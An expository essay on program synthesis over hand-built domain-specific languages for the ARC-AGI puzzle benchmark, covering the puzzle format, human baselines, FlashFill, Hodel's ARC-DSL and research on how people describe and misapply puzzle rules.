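# Program synthesis over hand-built languages as a route to abstract reasoning in AI

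## Grid puzzles, programs and hand-built languages

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs from a description of what they should do. The description may be a logical formula or an English sentence, but often it is only a few example inputs with their outputs, and the task is to find a program that turns each input into its output. For example, a spreadsheet feature can reformat a column of dates after the user retypes two or three of them in the new format.

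One proposal for making AI reason flexibly starts from program synthesis over a hand-built language. People write a small programming language whose operations are basic transformations, such as mirroring a picture or picking out its biggest shape. A computer then searches for a combination of those operations that fits a few examples of a new task. A correct combination also gives the answer for cases the examples did not cover.

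The main testing ground for the proposal is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI), a collection of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a single task is a poor measure of intelligence, since developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he made every puzzle different from the others. He wrote that, for a researcher trying to solve it, ARC is "perhaps best understood as a program synthesis benchmark".

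### The format of a puzzle

An ARC puzzle consists of pairs of grids. Each grid is a rectangle of coloured cells, at most 30 by 30, in up to ten colours, and a computer receives it as rows of digits from 0 to 9. Each training pair, of which there are usually two to five, shows an input grid and its output grid. One hidden rule turns every input into its output. The solver then gets a test input, or two or three in some puzzles, and must build each missing output grid from scratch, including its height and width.

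The *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* from ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, requires the grid's shape and the colour of every cell to match, so an output with 399 of 400 cells correct earns no credit. The solver gets two guesses for each test input. Chollet originally allowed three, to account for manual errors and slightly ambiguous puzzles. Random guessing is very unlikely to succeed with either limit, because a 10-by-10 grid in ten colours can be filled in 10^100 ways.

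### A toy language and a worked puzzle

The invented puzzle below has two training pairs and is smaller and easier than most real ones. The digit 0 stands for the black background, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 4 for yellow.

```
Training pair 1             Training pair 2
input       output          input       output
3 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 2       0 0 0 4 4   2 2 0 0 0
3 0 0 1 1   0 0 0 0 2       0 1 0 4 0   0 2 0 0 0
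3 3 0 0 0   0 0 0 2 2       0 0 0 4 0   0 2 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0
```

The rule is to keep the largest object, colour it red and mirror the grid from left to right. A computer needs this in some definite form, and a domain-specific language (DSL) supplies one. A DSL is a small programming language for one kind of problem, and it is "hand-built" when people chose its operations. Each basic operation is a primitive. A toy DSL for this puzzle might have six:

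| Primitive | What it does to a grid |
|---|---|
| `largest` | keeps the object with the most cells and blanks everything else |
| `tallest` | keeps the object that spans the most rows and blanks everything else |
| `recolour(c)` | paints every non-background cell in colour c |
| `mirror` | swaps left and right |
| `flip` | swaps top and bottom |
| `crop` | cuts the grid down to the smallest rectangle that holds every non-background cell |

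An "object" here means a group of same-coloured, non-background cells that touch along their edges. Even this definition is a design decision, and it means the language would split the multicoloured objects that appear in some ARC puzzles.

Every primitive takes a grid and returns a grid, so any of them can follow any other. Since `recolour` needs a colour and there are nine besides the background, a program has 14 possible moves at each step. The rule of the puzzle is a program of three steps:

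`largest → recolour(red) → mirror`

The number of primitives in such a chain is its depth, in this case three. Suppose that the test input contains a magenta bar (6) and a yellow block (4). The program then runs as follows, with each column showing the grid after one more step:

```
test input   largest     recolour(red)   mirror
6 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0
6 0 4 4 4    0 0 4 4 4   0 0 2 2 2       2 2 2 0 0
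6 0 4 4 0    0 0 4 4 0   0 0 2 2 0       0 2 2 0 0
0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0
```

The yellow block has five cells and the magenta bar has three, so `largest` keeps the block. The last grid is the answer. Applying the steps in some other orders, such as mirroring first, produces the same grid, so several programs can express the same rule.

If the first step is replaced with `tallest`, the program still reproduces both training outputs, because the largest object in each pair is also the tallest. On the test input, however, it keeps the magenta bar and returns a red column at the right-hand edge, which is wrong. Both programs have training fit, meaning that they reproduce every training pair, and they are equally long, so neither training fit nor length distinguishes them. A careful puzzle-maker would add a third pair with a short, wide object, and a solver that had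 found both programs could use one guess on each.

People also occasionally find a rule that fits every training pair but gives the wrong test answer. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for DSL programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. They found programs for about half of the errors they considered. In 1.7% of those, the program fitted every training pair, so the person had found a rule that was arguably as good as the intended one. In another 20.9%, the program fitted some training pairs but failed on others. Running each candidate program on all the training pairs prevents a machine from making only the second kind of error.

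In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) use "induction" to mean finding an explicit program and then running it on the test input. In the alternative, transduction, a neural network receives the training pairs and the test input and predicts the output grid directly, which for the toy puzzle means predicting twenty digits. Both methods can produce the same grid, but induction also produces a rule that a person can read and apply to a new input.

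### Core knowledge

The toy primitives seem natural because they draw on notions that nearly everyone has. Using `largest` requires dividing a scene into objects and comparing their sizes, and `mirror` relies on left-right symmetry. Psychologists use the term core knowledge for a small set of such notions that children typically have before the age of four, and Chollet tried to make ARC depend on nothing else. His list includes objects, which hold together, persist behind obstacles or under noise, and affect one another by contact. It also includes counting and comparing small numbers (up to about ten), elementary geometry such as lines, symmetry, rotation and being inside or outside something, and a sense that some processes are directed at a goal. He excluded language, pictures of real things and facts learned at school.

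The restriction is meant to make comparisons fair, since a person and a machine that start from roughly the same knowledge differ, in principle, only in how they use it. It also gives the designer of a DSL a rough specification, because a language for ARC has to turn these notions into operations. Chollet conceded that the specification is uncertain, because psychologists still dispute what people know innately and he was not sure that his puzzles capture it.

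### Three versions and their data sets

ARC-AGI-1 is the original collection, from 2019. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the same format, but its puzzles combine several interacting rules, partly because brute-force program search could solve many of the old ones. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces this format with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by playing.

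Scores on the third version also mean something different. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines the score for a level as the number of actions a fairly efficient human needs when playing it for the first time, divided by the number the player takes, with the result squared. A system that takes 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1% for that level. A score of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not mean that the system solved half the games, and it is not comparable to 50% on the grid puzzles.

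Each version comes in parts that differ in who may see them.

| | Public, for training or demonstration | Public, for evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 puzzles | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 puzzles, many from ARC-AGI-1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | none | 55 | 55 |

Anyone can download the public sets, so models may have trained on them. The foundation doesn't publish the semi-private sets, but it uses them to test commercial models, which means sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, and they might leak. It uses the private sets only to score competition entries that run without an internet connection.

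Solvers have generally found ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles easier than its private ones, so a public score can overstate a system's ability. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) corrected this by sorting puzzles so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between the three evaluation sets. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are deliberately harder than its public ones and use different mechanics.

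### How well people do

Chollet designed the puzzles to be easy for people, and they mostly are for a motivated person. Two people who tried the private set of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. The average score is much lower. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five of the 800 public puzzles each, with no time limit. Participants learned after each guess whether it was right.

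| Share of puzzles solved, on average | First guess | Within two guesses | Within three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 public training set | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |

The two-guess column is the one to compare with AI systems' scores. About a quarter of the people on the evaluation set dropped out before finishing, so the 60.2% could be anywhere from 52.4% to 65.4%, depending on what one assumes about how they would have done. LeGris and colleagues also warn that such an average describes what a paid internet worker will typically do at a certain rate of pay, which is not the same as what people are able to do. Their data are clearer about ability. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one of the ten or so people who tried the puzzle solved it. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 can therefore mean 60% or 98%, and anyone who claims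 that a system has reached it needs to specify which.

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation ran its own in-person tests with 407 members of the public, who were paid a fee for the session plus five dollars for each puzzle solved. On the puzzles that made it into the evaluation sets, participants solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted, and the average success rate per puzzle was 75%. Across all candidate puzzles, the median time for a successful answer was 2.2 minutes. Performance had no clear relation to programming experience or mathematical background, which fits the aim of testing reasoning without specialist knowledge.

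The foundation also reports that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. It discarded any puzzle that fewer than two people had solved, so the figure had to be 100%, and it doesn't show that any one person can solve every puzzle. The same goes for ARC-AGI-3, which includes only games that at least two people finished. Success rates there vary between games. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ten out of ten players finished one of the public games and six out of twelve finished another.

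Machines have since passed the human average on the grid puzzles. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports that one language-model system scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 competition's public leaderboard. The proposal about hand-built languages still has to be judged on its own merits, and the difficulty lies in Chollet's original condition that neither the solver nor the people who built it should know the test puzzles in advance. Whoever writes a DSL must therefore choose its primitives for puzzles they have never seen. The toy language handles the puzzle above because its six primitives were chosen for that puzzle. No amount of searching will let it count objects or extend a line until it hits a wall. Can people write a language and a way of searching it that together produce reasoning able to adapt to tasks the designers did not foresee?

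## The argument for searching a hand-built language

In 2019 Chollet knew of no machine-learning technique that could make real headway on ARC, so he sketched a solver that might. Its first component is a domain-specific language (DSL) that can express a solution to any ARC puzzle. The designers would write core knowledge into it as operations abstract enough to combine freely, making it a kind of "human-like reasoning DSL". Chollet thought that building such a language was critical to progress towards general AI. He also recognized that it would be hard, because he had deliberately left the set of possible puzzles without a formal definition, so nobody can list what the language has to cover.

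Given a puzzle, the solver would generate candidate programs that turn the training inputs into the training outputs, reusing pieces of programs that had solved earlier puzzles. It would then rank the candidates by simplicity or by how likely they are to be right, perhaps with a measure trained on solutions to the public training puzzles. It would run the top three on the test input, one for each guess the rules allowed at the time. Chollet did not expect that simply choosing the shortest program that fits would work well.

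He argued that a human-level ARC solver would let people program a machine by demonstration alone, for a wide range of tasks that now take human-like reasoning. His reasons were that people's scores on similar tests predict how well they do at other mental tasks, and that a solver built on the same core knowledge as people should be useful over roughly the same range of problems. He called all this highly speculative, and compared it to AI pioneer Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress on chess would carry over to broad abilities.

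The argument needs four premises:

1. A language that people write in advance can express the rules of puzzles they have not seen.
2. A computer can find a program for the rule within a limited budget of time and computing power.
3. Among the programs that reproduce the training pairs, the computer can pick one that is also right on the test input.
4. A system that does all this across many novel tasks is reasoning flexibly.

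The premises about expression and search are hard to satisfy together. *ARC-AGI 2025* (2025), a review of ARC research, describes a solver that lists every possible program in a general-purpose language such as Python, roughly from shortest to longest, and stops at the first one that reproduces all the training pairs. Python can express any rule that a computer can follow, so a fitting program must exist. However, most strings of characters are not valid Python, and most valid programs have nothing to do with grids, so the search would take far too long. A good DSL makes the useful programs short and leaves out most of the useless ones, but it may be unable to express some rules.

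### What programs offer

The main reason for optimism is that a few primitives can be combined into many programs. The toy language above has 14 possible moves at each step, so it has 14 programs of depth one, 196 of depth two, 2,744 of depth three and more than seven million of depth six. Adding a fifteenth move would add one program at depth one and 631 at depth three. The designers' work grows with the number of primitives, while the number of programs grows exponentially with depth. The language can therefore contain programs its designers never thought of, such as "keep the largest object, colour it red and mirror the grid".

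The number of possible programs overstates their variety. For example, mirroring a grid twice across the same axis leaves it unchanged. Combining primitives also can't add an idea that they lack. As the number of programs grows, the language can express more, but it takes more computation to search.

The next advantage is that a candidate program can be checked exactly against the training pairs. It passes or fails however it was generated, so even a crude generator can be useful if it produces one correct program among thousands of wrong ones. Transduction, by contrast, produces no separate rule to check.

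A few examples can also be enough to identify the right program, because the language rules out so much beforehand. The toy language has 2,954 programs of up to three steps, so singling out one takes about 12 bits, or twelve yes-or-no answers. One 4-by-5 output grid in ten colours can carry up to 66 bits. A program unrelated to the puzzle is therefore very unlikely to reproduce both training outputs by accident. The main risk is a related program that happens to agree with the right one on the examples, as `largest` and `tallest` did.

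A correct program also keeps working on inputs that look nothing like the examples. The `mirror` operation does the same thing to a 30-by-30 grid as to a 4-by-5 one. In their talk *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Mike Knoop and Chollet (2024), who founded the ARC Prize competition together, similarly noted that someone who knows how to add can add any numbers, including ones they have never seen. Finally, a person can read the program, which matters in practice.

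### FlashFill

Microsoft Excel has included a system of this kind, FlashFill, since its 2013 version. It infers a text transformation from one or two examples and fills in the rest of the column. Its inventor, Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research, had studied online help forums and noticed that people usually explained what they wanted by giving examples. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) describes a case in which the user types "ACM" next to "Association of Computing Machinery". From this one example, the tool finds a program that joins the capital letters in order, which produces "POPL" for "Principles Of Programming Languages".

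Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, tested a prototype on more than 100 tasks from Excel help forums and the Excel team. The prototype took less than a tenth of a second per task on average. One round of interaction was typically enough if the user gave an example of each format in the column, and no task took more than four rounds.

This speed comes from the design of the language. A FlashFill program builds its output by joining pieces, and a simple piece is either fixed text or a stretch copied from the input. The program locates each stretch by its position or by patterns, such as "the second number" or "everything after the first hyphen". Programs can also repeat a piece in a loop or vary their steps according to the input's format. Gulwani left out some standard pattern features, including "either this or that", because they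 would prevent a computer from efficiently listing the patterns that match at a given spot.

Blind search would build such programs one by one, run them, and discard those with the wrong output. FlashFill starts from the output and works out what the pieces must have been. *FlashMeta* (Polozov and Gulwani, 2015) turned this method into a general framework, and explains it with the example of a user who wants to change a phone number from `323-708-7700` to `(323) 708-7700`.

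If the program joins two texts, the output is the first text followed by the second. The output has 14 characters, so there are 13 places to cut it. If the first text is `(323)` with the space after it, the second must be `708-7700`, which the computer can divide in the same way. When it reaches a piece that it does not divide further, such as `708`, it looks for that piece in the input. `708` occurs there once, so the computer only has to list ways of describing where it starts and ends. An opening bracket occurs nowhere in the input, so it must be fixed text.

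Every program built in this way gives the right output for the example. The method also avoids repeated work, because the computer needs to solve each stretch of neighbouring characters only once. There are 2^13, or 8,192, ways to cut 14 characters into pieces, but only 105 such stretches. According to Polozov and Gulwani, as many as 10^30 programs in a practical language may fit the examples. FlashFill stores such sets compactly by sharing their common parts, and a further example in the same format narrows the set to programs that fit both. FlashFill then ranks the remaining programs by preferences that Gulwani chose, such as copying from the input rather than inserting fixed text.

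All this relies on the fact that joining texts leaves the parts intact in the result. Many operations don't preserve their inputs this way. Polozov and Gulwani give the example of bitwise OR, which combines two binary numbers by writing a 1 wherever either of them has a 1. If the result is a row of 32 ones, 3^32 pairs of numbers could have produced it, or nearly two million billion. Undoing a multiplication means finding the factors of a number, which is infeasible when the number is large enough.

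Grid operations also vary in how easy they are to undo. Undoing `mirror` is trivial. Undoing `recolour(red)` is harder. The first training output of the toy puzzle has four red cells, and each could previously have had any of nine colours, which makes 6,561 possible grids. Undoing `largest` is worse, because a huge number of arrangements of smaller objects could have filled the blank cells. A designer can narrow the options by consulting the input, as FlashFill does when it looks for `708`, but has to work out how to do so for each operation. *FlashFill++* (Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual recipe as a small, carefully designed language with easily inverted operations at the top and easily enumerated ones at the bottom. Text formatting suits that recipe, but Gulwani still needed a year to develop a robust prototype, and the Excel team took another six months to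 turn it into a product.

FlashFill is good evidence that search can succeed in a well-chosen language. Gulwani found no task that his language could express but his algorithm failed to solve. He did find several tasks that the language could not express, mostly ones that depend on what the text means, such as turning a date into a day of the week. Gulwani and colleagues later extended the language with lookup tables so that it could, for instance, convert "6-3-2008" into "Jun 3rd, 2008". People repaired the language after seeing where it fell short, which the designer of an ARC solver can do for public puzzles but not for hidden ones.

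FlashFill is also a weaker precedent for choosing the right program, because its users help. They can correct a wrong entry in the column, which gives the system another example. The prototype highlighted the rows on which the remaining programs disagreed. An ARC solver has only the training pairs and two guesses.

One of Gulwani's cases shows how a program can produce correct outputs from a wrong rule, and how reading the program can reveal the error. His colleague Ben Zorn had a list of web addresses with visit counts, and wanted to keep the counts for addresses in a "pictures" folder and put zero for the rest. The language had no operation for finding the word "pictures", yet the tool filled in the column correctly. When Gulwani's team read the program, they saw that it checked for six slashes in the address, which all the pictures addresses had and none of the others did. The program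 would have wrongly given a zero to a file placed directly in that folder, because its address would have had only five slashes.

### Chollet's 2024 restatement

In his 2024 talk with Knoop, Chollet still wanted to search over combinations of operators from a DSL. He pointed out that the winning entries in the first ARC competition, in 2020, had all used program synthesis. He said that deep learning fits a smooth function to data and so needs examples that densely cover the problem, while program synthesis needs very few. The obstacle for program synthesis is that the number of possible programs explodes as they get longer.

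Chollet proposed using recognition learned from experience to narrow an exact search. A chess player recognises a few promising moves from experience and calculates move by move only for those. Chollet also compared the idea to drawing a map of the Paris metro. Finding a route through a network of stations normally requires a search, but a map lets a traveller guess distances and directions at a glance and ignore most routes.

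Knoop and Chollet list two ways to combine neural networks with program search. A network can serve as a perception layer, which divides a grid into objects and passes them to the search. It can also guide the search by proposing rough outlines of programs or reducing the number of branches to try at each step. For ARC, Chollet suggested training a network to map grids to points in a space where related grids lie close together. A line from the input grid to the output grid would then pass near the intermediate grids, which would suggest the steps of the program. He also proposed a similar map of programs. He offered both as research directions and said work on them had barely begun.

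The 2019 sketch used learning mainly to rank finished candidates. In the 2024 restatement, learning also decides which candidates the computer generates, so the premise about search now depends on how good the learned guide is. Exact checking still rejects a suggested program that fails on the training pairs, but it can't recover a good program that the guide never suggests. This is a risk because a guide trained on old puzzles is likely to be least reliable on unfamiliar ones, and Chollet argued in the same talk that deep learning copes badly with novelty. Combining search with a learned guide can work only if unfamiliar puzzles are made of steps that the guide can recognise.

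The other change is in what would count as success. Knoop argued that brute-force search shows skill without intelligence, because a person solving an ARC puzzle sees a couple of possible rules and checks them instead of testing millions of programs. This fits Chollet's formal measure of intelligence, which is based on how efficiently a system learns. In their view, a solver could therefore satisfy the first three premises by enumeration alone and still not reason flexibly.

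Chollet soon applied the idea of guided program search more widely. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, he describes o3, a language model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, as "a form of deep learning-guided program search". The "programs" here are the model's chains of reasoning in ordinary language. If these count as programs, nobody has to write a DSL, but a computer also can't run them on the training pairs to check them exactly, so one of the best reasons for program search no longer applies.

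Chollet and Knoop have since founded the company Ndea to pursue guided program synthesis. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes their plan, in which deep learning extracts reusable building blocks from large datasets and the system adds new ones to its library as it solves problems. People would then no longer have to foresee every primitive. Other researchers still write the language themselves. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) presents an ARC solver whose programs manipulate objects in a purpose-built DSL.

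## What a hand-built language can express

Even if a language contains a program that follows a puzzle's rule, the shortest such program may be too long for any search to find. Its length depends on how the language divides up the grid. "Keep the largest object" takes one step if the language picks out the same objects as the puzzle-maker did, but many steps if the program has to build those objects cell by cell.

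### Hodel's ARC-DSL

Much of the evidence comes from ARC-DSL, which Michael Hodel released in 2023. According to *Domain Specific Language for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-DSL-LLM)* (mdda, 2024), Hodel wanted the language to be expressive enough for any ARC puzzle, but with few primitives, each useful for many puzzles. As a proof of concept, he wrote a solver (a program for one particular puzzle) for each of the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

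LeGris and colleagues, who used ARC-DSL in their 2026 study of people's wrong answers, count 160 primitives in it. Unlike the toy primitives, these handle numbers, colours, positions, objects and sets of objects as well as grids, and each accepts only certain types of input. For example, `height` returns a number, which can then be used as input to any primitive that takes one. Some primitives take other primitives as inputs. `compose` joins two operations into one that runs them in turn, and `branch` chooses between two options depending on a condition. These features make ARC-DSL much closer to a general programming language than the toy language is.

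Andrews (2024), in *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge*, reproduces one of the shorter solvers. Its puzzle shows green outlines on a black background, and the rule is to fill the areas they enclose with yellow. On a small invented grid, that looks like this:

```
input (I)      output (O)
0 0 3 0 0      0 0 3 0 0
0 3 0 3 0      0 3 4 3 0
0 0 3 0 0      0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
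```

The solver has six lines. Each calls one primitive and gives the result a name that later lines can use.

| Line | What it does | Result on the small grid |
|---|---|---|
| `x1 = objects(I, T, F, F)` | divides the grid into objects | four green cells, the black cell in the middle, and the black area around the outside |
| `x2 = colorfilter(x1, ZERO)` | keeps the black objects | the middle cell and the outside area |
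| `x3 = rbind(bordering, I)` | makes a test: does an object touch the edge of this grid? | a test, not yet applied |
| `x4 = compose(flip, x3)` | reverses the test, so that it picks objects that do not touch the edge | a test, not yet applied |
| `x5 = mfilter(x2, x4)` | applies the test to the black objects and pools the cells of those that pass | the middle cell |
| `O = fill(I, FOUR, x5)` | paints those cells yellow | the output grid |

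(`flip` turns true into false here and has nothing to do with the toy primitive of the same name.)

The letters in the first line are switches, set to true or false. With these settings, `objects` requires each object to have a single colour, does not join cells that touch only at their corners, and counts patches of background as objects. If the switch for corners were set the other way, the middle cell would join the outside area through the gaps between the green cells. The combined area would touch the edge, so the program would paint nothing.

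A person would probably describe the rule as "fill in the insides", but the solver has no primitive for "inside". It relies on the fact that a black area that does not reach the edge of the grid must have something around it. Andrews points out this gap and also found stranger solvers. Hodel's constants stood for both colours and small numbers, and some solvers calculated one colour by doubling another. Such a program can produce all the right grids without following a rule that a person would recognise. Andrews rewrote the solvers to remove these tricks, and all 400 still work.

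Six calls is short for a program in this language. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) adds a second program for each training puzzle, often building on the original solver. These programs check new examples that vary more than the original ones, and the median program makes 18 primitive calls. LeGris and colleagues compare correct programs of 7 and 28 lines to illustrate how people's errors change with program length.

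Hodel also notes that the rule behind a puzzle is not well defined, because people know it only through a few examples. For six puzzles, the second program fails on one of the original examples. So a language "expresses a rule" only in the sense that one of its programs gives the right answer on the grids someone has checked.

### Puzzles the designer did not use

Hodel could add a primitive whenever a training puzzle needed one, so the 400 solvers do not show that the language works on unseen puzzles. *CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) reports that he designed ARC-DSL using only the training puzzles, while some other designers also drew on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. The evaluation puzzles are therefore a fair test of his language.

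LeGris and colleagues ran this test as a first step toward describing people's wrong answers as small changes to a correct program. Nobody had written correct programs for the evaluation puzzles, so they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model from Google, a full description of ARC-DSL, each puzzle, and five training puzzles with Hodel's solvers. They sampled five programs per puzzle and kept the shortest correct one. This produced programs for 361 of the 392 evaluation puzzles (92%) that people had got wrong at least once.

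They did this without extending the language, and prohibited the model from using anything outside ARC-DSL, including Python's own arithmetic, newly defined functions and numbers typed in directly. The 92% is a minimum, because some of the 31 failures may reflect the model's limits rather than the language's, and a sixth attempt might have succeeded. The model may have seen solutions to these puzzles, which have been public since 2019, but that doesn't affect whether the language can express them. It would be a serious objection to a claim about the model's reasoning.

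This is strong evidence that one person can write a language that covers most puzzles he did not design it for. However, the evaluation puzzles come from the same author and collection as the training puzzles, so they are only partly unfamiliar. And with primitives such as `compose` and `branch`, long ARC-DSL programs can express a great deal, so the existence of a program doesn't mean that a search could find it.

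Butt and colleagues' system, CodeIt, attempted the same evaluation puzzles in the same language. It used a small language model that learned from its own attempts, and it solved 59 of the 400. The language could express a correct program for at least 302 of the puzzles that CodeIt failed to solve, so those failures were due to the search. On a separate set of validation puzzles, CodeIt often learned to use the right primitives but solved none whose known solution had more than 11 lines. Its model was far weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so we can infer little from these results about what search can achieve in 2026.

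The evidence for ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules, is less clear. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, describe the most recent attempt to build a language for it. They first designed two prototypes by hand. One transformed whole grids and single cells, and the other parsed each grid into a tree of related objects. Neither could express enough of the 1,000 training puzzles. They then had a language model list up to three main concepts for each training puzzle, and worked through the most common concepts in six stages, adding operations and checking them on the puzzles that needed them. An AI coding assistant helped, so the resulting 91 functions are only partly hand-built. About half of them deal with objects and their relations, and the rest with cells and rectangular regions.

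Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues tested the language on 120 public evaluation puzzles they had not inspected, with a language model writing the programs. For 106 of the puzzles, their system found a program that reproduced every training pair. Fewer programs were right on the test input, and the runs that used the language solved 72 puzzles in total. Adding runs in which the model wrote ordinary Python raised the total to 81. The language may still be able to express solutions to the nine extra puzzles. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the model writes better Python because it saw so much of it in training. Their instructions also only encouraged the model to use the language, whereas those of LeGris and colleagues restricted it to ARC-DSL. The experiment therefore gives no firm figure for how much of ARC-AGI-2 the 91 functions cover.

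### Wrong rules as programs

If a language captures the terms people think in when solving these puzzles, it should also express the wrong rules they come up with. LeGris and colleagues tested this on 7,402 wrong answers, after removing likely mouse slips, blank grids and copies of the grids on display. For each answer, they showed a language model the correct program and the person's grid, and asked it to reproduce the grid by changing at most two, four or eight lines of the program. They ran every proposed program and accepted it only if its output matched the person's grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells in all but the smallest grids.

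Programs in the language reproduced about half of the wrong answers, and these programs were on average about three edits away from the correct one. In one puzzle, the solver must paint the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that paints the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two training pairs but fails for the third. In about 45% of the explained errors on the training puzzles, the person likewise changed the grid in the right way but based the change on the wrong property.

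The researchers also tried all 16.7 million possible single-line changes to Hodel's 400 solvers, which took about 16 hours on 52 processor cores. These changes reproduced 26% of the wrong answers to the training puzzles, compared with 52% for the language model's edits. The exhaustive search did worse because many errors need changes to several lines. It tried about 42,000 changes per solver, and trying pairs of changes would raise that to hundreds of millions. The language model made only 15 proposals per wrong answer, yet it found 89% of the matching programs that the exhaustive search had found.

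These results suggest that many of Hodel's primitives correspond to distinctions that people make, such as "rightmost" and "least common". But some primitives only convert one type of data into another, and LeGris and colleagues see no clear mental counterpart for them. The edits could only replace lines, not add them, so the method would probably miss any wrong rule more elaborate than the right one. The unexplained half may reflect such rules, rules further from the correct program, or no consistent rule at all.

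### What counts as an object

The three switches of `objects` give ARC-DSL eight ways to divide a grid, and a program has to choose one before it does anything else with objects. Ouellette (2024), in *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI*, ran into the same problem while extending another language. The first version had 74 primitives, all of which turned grids into grids. The second had 89, including six ways to detect objects, because what counts as an object tends to change from one puzzle to the next. The third had 98 and could also select objects by properties such as size and symmetry. Ouellette was studying search, and so assumed that the language contained every primitive the test puzzles needed, an assumption that a competitor facing hidden puzzles can't make.

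Several languages are built around objects. In *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025), a program consists of rules, each with a condition and an action, such as recolouring, that applies to every object meeting the condition. "Paint all the small objects red" is a single rule, whereas ARC-DSL takes several lines to find the objects, build a test, apply it and paint the result. *Abductive Symbolic Solver on Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024) describes a language in two parts, one for properties of grids and objects and one for transformations. The system uses the properties to build a network of facts about the puzzle before searching for transformations. The solver ARGA also represents the grid as a network, with objects as its nodes and their spatial relations as the links.

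Other researchers have translated puzzles into existing formal languages to use solvers developed for other purposes. Lei, Lipovetzky and Ehinger treat a puzzle as a problem in generalized planning, which looks for one plan that reaches the goal from many different starting points. For ARC, the starting points are the training inputs and the goals are their outputs. They write the puzzle in a standard planning language and supply the objects through separate functions. In inductive logic programming, the designer provides relations such as "touches" or "has the same colour as", and the computer looks for logical rules that derive the outputs from them. In both cases, someone still has to choose the objects and relations the solver starts from.

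These languages allow short programs for rules about objects, but they cover fewer other rules. One of Ouellette's examples lays the left half of a grid over the right half and paints every non-black cell of the result green. A language of whole-grid operations can express this with four primitives, but a language where every action applies to an object has no natural way to express it, because neither half is an object in the usual sense. The two failed prototypes of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also suggest this tradeoff, since one worked on grids and cells, the other worked on objects, and neither was enough alone.

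### How people explain the rules to one another

People can usually describe the rule of an ARC puzzle without choosing a set of primitives first. Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) studied how they do this in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, using a game for pairs of online workers. A "describer" saw a puzzle and wrote instructions in plain English, covering what the input would look like, how large the output should be and what to do. A "builder" then had to draw the output for a new input, seeing only that input and the instructions. The researchers accepted instructions only after the describer had used them to solve the puzzle.

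At least one description led a builder to the right answer for 354 of the 400 training puzzles (88%), though later describers could see earlier descriptions that had passed the check. Individual builders drew the right grid only about half the time. Andrews, who looked at the raw data, thought people were surprisingly bad at describing the puzzles.

Plain English has the advantage over Hodel's language that nobody had to prepare it for ARC. It has no advantage in coverage, because Hodel's solvers cover all 400 of the same puzzles. The participants used 642 different words in the successful descriptions and relied on the builders to understand them. A describer can write that a shape moves until it "bumps into" another, while a programmer needs a primitive that does exactly this and has to know it exists.

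Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions by hand. About half of them mentioned objects, and three quarters of those described where the objects were in relation to something. People also used ideas familiar from programming, such as loops and conditions, without anyone asking them to. But much of the text did not tell the builder to do anything. An invented description of the yellow-filling puzzle shows the main types:

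- Framing, which tells the builder which ideas are relevant: "You will see green outlines on a black background."
- Procedure, which gives the steps: "Fill the space inside each outline with yellow."
- Validation, which lets the builder check the result: "No yellow should touch the edge of the grid."
- Clarification, which says the same thing in another way: "In other words, colour in the holes."

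Only the procedure has a counterpart in Hodel's solver, though framing and validation were each about as common in the descriptions. Acquaviva and colleagues attribute this to English being expressive but ambiguous. Describers expect the procedure to be misread, so they add other information to help the builder settle on the right meaning. A program in a DSL needs no such help because each primitive has one meaning, but it can use only the meanings that the designer put in.

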